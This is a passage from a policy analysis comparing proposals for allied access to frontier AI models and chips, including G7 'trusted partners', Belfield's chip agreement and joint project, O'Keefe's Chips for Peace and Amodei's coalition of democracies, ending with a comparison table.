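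Both claims can be true, because a partner can add a second supplier without leaving the first. Clayton and colleagues calculate that a dominant state's power rises steeply as it approaches control of an entire supply. A state that controls 85 percent has much less power than one that controls 95 percent, because the extra 10 percent gives a medium-sized country a real alternative. Washington could therefore lose much of its leverage even if American companies lost few customers. There is little sign that this has happened yet, but sales figures alone would not show it.

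### States outside the alliances

Poorer countries have fewer of these options, and a basic backup costs a small economy as much as a large one. If a small country faces an 18 percent yearly chance of a cut-off that would cost it $200 million, a backup that avoids half the loss would save an expected $18 million a year, far below its $100 million cost. Six such countries sharing one backup would save $108 million a year between them, barely enough to justify it, and they would have to agree on where to put it and who would use it first.

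Some partner states are building the AI models they can afford. RUSI lists Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa. Such models can fill gaps. For example, SEA-LION reportedly handles Indonesian languages better than leading commercial models. Kenya is using its geothermal energy to attract foreign data centres, although the hardware and platforms remain foreign. But these efforts do not give a country the best tools for finding flaws in its own power grid.

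RUSI warns that selective access widens the gap between AI "haves and have-nots". The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and most countries could not afford much more of it under open sales, so selective access did not create the gap. Withholding tools for cyberattacks also protects poor countries, which are often easy targets. In 2022, a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency.

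The objection is much stronger for defence. The reported list of 15 countries in Anthropic's Project Glasswing included none in Africa or Latin America. Those regions still benefit when a partner fixes a flaw in widely used software, if local operators install the fix. They get no such help with software written for a single ministry or electricity company, which attackers can search for flaws using any open-weight model that is capable enough.

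## Proposals for a standing allied access regime

Several writers have proposed permanent arrangements under which partner states would know what access they have and on what terms. All face two difficulties. A US president can withdraw access that a predecessor promised. Each new member also makes the arrangement more legitimate but adds a place from which the technology could be stolen or smuggled.

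### The G7's "trusted partners"

Governments began discussing one such arrangement within days of the June order. On the sidelines of the opening dinner at the G7 summit in Evian, delegates talked to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign users. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites a diplomatic source who said the partners could be countries or companies. These partners would have used the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

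European leaders appealed to American self-interest. Macron warned that cut-offs would hurt American AI companies and said he expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, pointed out that American and European financial systems are interconnected. Diplomats told The National that the talks were "delicate and evolving". In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to study AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, but they did not create an access scheme.

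The idea then developed into a scheme for companies. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick called the American organisations that could use Mythos 5 again "trusted partners". Four days later he lifted the controls for everyone, which removed the urgency. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) says that the White House started dictating in July which companies could use new models, a claim that came from two people who spoke to CNBC. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to a reprint of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). By September, a "trusted partner" programme let companies use the most advanced models before the public could. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes the programme as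 much sought after and poorly understood outside the administration.

No equivalent for countries is publicly known. Britain's experience suggests why allies want one. In September the White House wanted to review new American models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House relented in October, but no published rule stops it from making the same request again.

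Allies have accepted some of the duties that such a scheme would probably involve. In November's San Francisco Declaration, the signatories promised to do more to protect AI technology that would give a hostile state a large military or intelligence advantage. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (Park, 2026) reports that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were due to sign a week after the others. None of the published accounts of the declaration mentions guaranteed access to models in return.

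### Making a cut-off slower or more expensive

Chicago Policy Review calls for an allied-access framework that would give allies rights as well as duties. Allies would know what determines the level of capability they receive, when Washington can restrict it and what protects them from sudden withdrawal. The framework would have separate rules for hosted models and for transfers of weights. Allies with higher-tier access would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit onward transfer. Washington would keep the power to revoke access as an emergency safeguard, not as a routine bargaining tool.

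The proposal leaves out the details that would make it binding. It doesn't specify an inspector, a legal form, or a penalty if the United States breaks its side of the agreement. The framework could, for example, require 30 days' notice except in an emergency, with emergency orders expiring after ten days unless officials showed allies their evidence. Under those rules, Lutnick could still have cut off Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, but he would have had to produce the evidence or restore access by 22 June, eight days before he actually lifted the controls.

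A later president could cancel such a framework if it rested only on an executive order. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, but it would almost certainly contain a national security exception, which an official acting in haste could interpret too broadly. The framework would therefore make a cut-off slower and more embarrassing without ruling it out. It would be better at limiting leakage, because partners would mostly get hosted access. An extra member would add some risk of misuse and distillation but no extra copy of the weights, so Washington could include many countries at the lower tiers.

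Leicht's *Cut Off*, published a month before the order, proposes protecting allied access through commercial incentives rather than law. An allied government would offer American cloud companies subsidised electricity, or just a guaranteed supply, for new data centres. In return, the companies would sign contracts to keep providing frontier models. A company that broke its contract would lose the power supply to its expensive data centre. If the US government ordered companies to cut off access to the models, American technology companies with billions of dollars at stake would lobby against it.

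But a company will want compensation for that risk. Imagine a 500-megawatt data centre in Norway whose owner would lose $5 billion by abandoning it. If the government sells it power at $20 per megawatt-hour below the market price and it runs at full capacity, the company saves about $88 million a year. That covers the expected loss only if the chance of abandonment is below about 1.8 percent a year. At 10 percent, the discount would have to be about $114 per megawatt-hour, which is probably more than the electricity costs. Leicht acknowledges that the incentive has to match the risk, and hopes companies need chips and markets urgently enough that the two sides will agree on a price.

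His account of the politics also looks weaker since June. Amazon is one of the largest cloud companies, and its chief executive took the Fable findings to the Treasury. Cloud companies compete with one another and do not always oppose restrictions. Still, a contract, unlike a government's promise, does not lapse when a new president takes office. This approach suits countries with spare energy, such as Norway or Canada, much better than countries without it.

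### Chips in return for regulation

Two older proposals would tie access to how a country regulates AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would write safety and security standards and monitor whether countries met them. Only countries that did could buy large numbers of the most advanced chips, though others could qualify later by changing their rules. The agreement would leave ordinary chips unrestricted, since it would cover less than 1 percent of high-end chips.

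The agreement would need active help from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because companies there control the supply chain. Belfield would build it up in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets an identity number, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips it passes on, and auditors make random checks.
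3. Chips include security features, such as location checks or a requirement for continuing permission to operate.
4. Members withhold the chips from countries that do not meet the agency's standards.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes using the same leverage for a broader agreement. Members would regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undermining either commitment. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states that accepted the terms could join.

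O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly, and therefore proposes that members negotiate standards together and each write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and powerful members would also use intelligence and diplomacy to find violations. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced chips and models. Members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already assess one another.

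Both schemes make it harder for one government to change its mind, at least in principle. If an agency judges compliance, an American official who wants to punish an ally against its verdict has to explain why. O'Keefe also wants procedures that check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". But the agency could not force the Commerce Department to grant a licence. The other chip-producing members could retaliate, though this would do them some harm, while a member that only buys chips could do little. An agency would also take years to become useful. Belfield points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed its model for inspections about thirteen years after its founding.

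Belfield relied on assessments that chip smuggling was small and insignificant. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, so those assessments now look too optimistic. A chip regime can still survive some smuggling, because chips age and a member that breaks the rules stops getting new ones.

O'Keefe worries more about a member that collects its benefits and then leaves. He wants benefits that help the recipient but do not let it leave with chips or weights. The possible benefits he lists include subsidised access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for local institutions, and cash. Hosted access easily meets that condition, and cash does not harm non-proliferation unless the recipient spends it on a rival programme. Local chips and expertise are riskier, but they are what a government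 seeking independence wants most. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to help design the package from the start, which might at least show what they would accept in place of hardware.

### A frontier model built with allies

Belfield's third relevant proposal is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would build frontier models together. Possible members include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries, along with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. The partnership would start with one pilot model. If that succeeded, it would build larger clusters and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by arranging for chipmakers to sell the best chips only to the partnership for a time.

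Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers. Belfield thinks a training run of 10^29 operations could need tens of millions of H100s, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. He ranks the partnership above both a private project and a purely American government project for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and preventing misuse, but second for security and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and he notes that researchers have not reached a consensus.

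Washington would make the final decisions. Allies could object or leave, but the main cluster would be in the United States under American security, so a government that left would abandon machines it had helped pay for. Britain and Canada had a similar experience after helping with the Manhattan Project.

Belfield suggests two ways of distributing the model. In the first, everyone uses it over a network from the central cluster. In the second, a licensed company or agency in each country receives the weights, adapts the model and offers it locally, while the International AI Agency watches for copying and dangerous modifications. The second would protect allies much better, because a country with its own copy could keep using the model during a dispute with Washington. But each extra copy is another target for thieves. No voting arrangement removes this conflict between protection from the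 supplier and security against theft, though encrypted weights with keys that last a month or so would reduce it.

### A coalition of democracies, and everyone outside it

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a looser arrangement in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published shortly before the June order. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment freely among its members and keeps both from adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another with AI and against it, and reject AI-powered repression, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards. Ideally, it would eventually include the whole world.

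Amodei's proposal would share more than the others, since it sets no quota on chips. But it does not guarantee access to models, create a body to verify the promises, or set a procedure for disputes. Less than two weeks after he published it, the United States, the coalition's most important prospective member, shut every other democracy out of Anthropic's best models. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if Chinese rivals had fewer chips. This is a reason to look for support for denying China chips from people who do not sell AI, though it does not make the argument wrong.

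Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a closed group can provide neither verification nor legitimacy. Inspectors need to go where the dangers are, including countries the coalition distrusts, and states are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. A pathogen designed with AI would also harm non-members. Ryan notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyber defences and hospitals with little spare capacity. He wants a UN process on verification, a central role for the most exposed states in setting standards, and a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition and the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

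Ryan admits that verification is hard. Talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, after about a decade, when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that governments should start early, which is sensible for rules about testing, incident reports and misuse, where a wide membership has few drawbacks. That does not mean every member should receive the models, since a UN member with no secure data centre can help set a safety standard without holding a copy of them.

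Outsiders could also receive money or services without joining. The global dividend fund that Clare, Manning and Dennis describe in their work on benefit-sharing could continue after a change of government if it owned its shares in AI companies outright. But the fund would not help a country repair its power grid's software this month. A service that delivers warnings and fixes would be more useful for that.

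The non-proliferation measures that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* have a narrower target, terrorists and other rogue actors. China has as much reason as the United States to fear terrorists using AI that has a virologist's expertise, so the two could in principle cooperate against this threat even while competing in everything else. The measures would also make an allied regime safer, but they do not determine which states get access.

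### Whether a coalition would speed up the race with China

Critics argue that any such alliance would lead to losing control of the technology faster. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the "entente" strategy, in which an alliance of democracies races to stay ahead in AI, is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* also criticizes the strategy's logic. If China expects a coalition to use advanced AI against it, Chinese leaders have a reason to spend more, test less and steal what they cannot build. That would be dangerous for everyone because, as O'Keefe warns, nobody can yet be sure of controlling systems smarter than people.

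Belfield replies that a coalition with a clear lead would have less need to hurry and could spend the extra time on safety. A joint project would also make it harder to prepare a surprise attack, because one leader would have to persuade several governments in secret. The partners would have to share plans and test results with one another anyway, and could give China edited versions to reassure it.

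This reply depends on how large the lead is. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, which does not leave much time for a pause. A larger lead might bring a different danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. A partnership that absorbed every Western project and bought all the best chips could easily look like such a bid.

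The objection therefore applies strongly to Belfield's partnership and to the parts of Amodei's plan that deny chips to China, but much less to rules about access. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022 without a coalition treaty, and promising Denmark a month's notice before cutting off a model gives China no new reason to race.

Neither O'Keefe nor Belfield treats China's exclusion as necessarily permanent. Belfield's chip agreement would let China regain access to advanced chips if it accepted verification, though he thinks a joint US-Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable. O'Keefe warns that China would seriously weaken his scheme if it built its own advanced chips and did not join.

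### Who should choose the members

In April 2026 Anthropic decided which foreign companies could prepare for Mythos. Few people, even among those who run AI companies, defend this as a permanent arrangement. Stargardter reports that at the G7 lunch OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." A company has customers to please, and it has no mandate to decide which of two rival governments deserves help or whether a hospital in Kenya matters more than a bank in Spain.

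The companies' best defence is that they acted when governments had no process of their own. They know how their models work and who is using them, and Anthropic can approve a defender in two days. Those are good reasons to let them check individual users under public rules, but not to let them decide which states qualify.

Giving the decision to the White House solves only part of the problem. Americans can vote their government out, but the foreigners it excludes cannot. The government has also so far published less about its "trusted partner" programme than Anthropic has about its own tiers. Belfield considers making decisions by consensus, by one vote per country, or by votes weighted by contribution, as at the World Bank. He expects the United States to reject all three because it could be outvoted or blocked.

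A workable compromise might be for members to agree on the criteria for access, an auditor to report which countries meet them, and the supplier to keep an emergency veto with a time limit and published reasons. The United States would lose little control over its most dangerous models, and a rejected country would at least know what to fix. A UN body would have more legitimacy as the judge, but some of the states helping to run it would be ones the regime was meant to exclude.

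### Members that stop being democratic

A government can join as a democracy and later use the technology to stay in power. Amodei would address this by making civil liberties a condition of membership. In an earlier essay, covered by The Decoder, he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He does not explain who would decide that a member had violated the membership condition.

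The regime could judge countries by how they use the models rather than by whether they count as democracies. An auditor can establish fairly quickly whether a country's police used a model to track opposition politicians, whereas experts argue for years about whether a country is still a democracy. A test of conduct could also cover partners that were never democracies, such as the United Arab Emirates. Members would still have to act on the result, and a unanimity rule can prevent that. In the EU, every other member must agree to the finding that allows a member's voting rights to be suspended, so one friendly government can block it. A coalition on AI would do better to require a large majority vote.

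The supplier cannot take back weights, so what happens next depends on what the member holds. This is a strong argument against sharing weights even with the closest allies, whose politics may be very different in ten years.

The United States is the hardest case. Current Affairs attacks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm an American government that the magazine considers aggressive and unhinged. Whether or not that opinion is right, the design has a gap, because members can expel a small buyer of chips but not the country that supplies the models. They could only stop sending the United States lithography machines and memory, and keep backups in case they need them.

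### The proposals compared

The table leaves out *Superintelligence Strategy* and the global fund, since neither has a membership.

| Proposal | Who may join | What is shared | What members promise | Who verifies | When access can end | What outsiders are offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 "trusted partners" | A few countries or companies | American frontier models | Never published | Never published | Never published | Nothing announced |
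| Chicago Policy Review | American allies, in tiers | Mainly hosted models | Security standards, incident reports, limits on users and onward transfer | Not specified | In an emergency | More limited models, closer monitoring |
| Leicht | Allies with sites and energy to offer | Guaranteed frontier access | Favourable terms for data centres | Not specified, presumably the parties to the contract | If the company breaks the contract or Washington intervenes | Nothing specific |
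| Belfield, chip agreement | States that meet the agency's standards | Large numbers of advanced chips | AI regulation and chip tracking | International agency and auditors | While a state fails the standards | A chance to qualify later |
| Belfield, partnership | The United States, democratic allies and companies | A jointly built model, hosted or as weights | Money, resources and strict security | International agency | When Washington decides, after consulting members | Possible agreements with rivals |
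| O'Keefe | Most states that accept the rules | Chips, models and other benefits | Safety regulation, benefit-sharing and export controls | International experts, other members and national intelligence | On expulsion for breaking the rules | Open membership, with export controls until they join |
| Amodei | Democracies first, then others that meet the standards | Chips, chipmaking equipment and joint defence | Coordinated safety rules, export controls and no AI-powered repression | Not specified | Not specified | Admission if they meet the standards, denial for adversaries |
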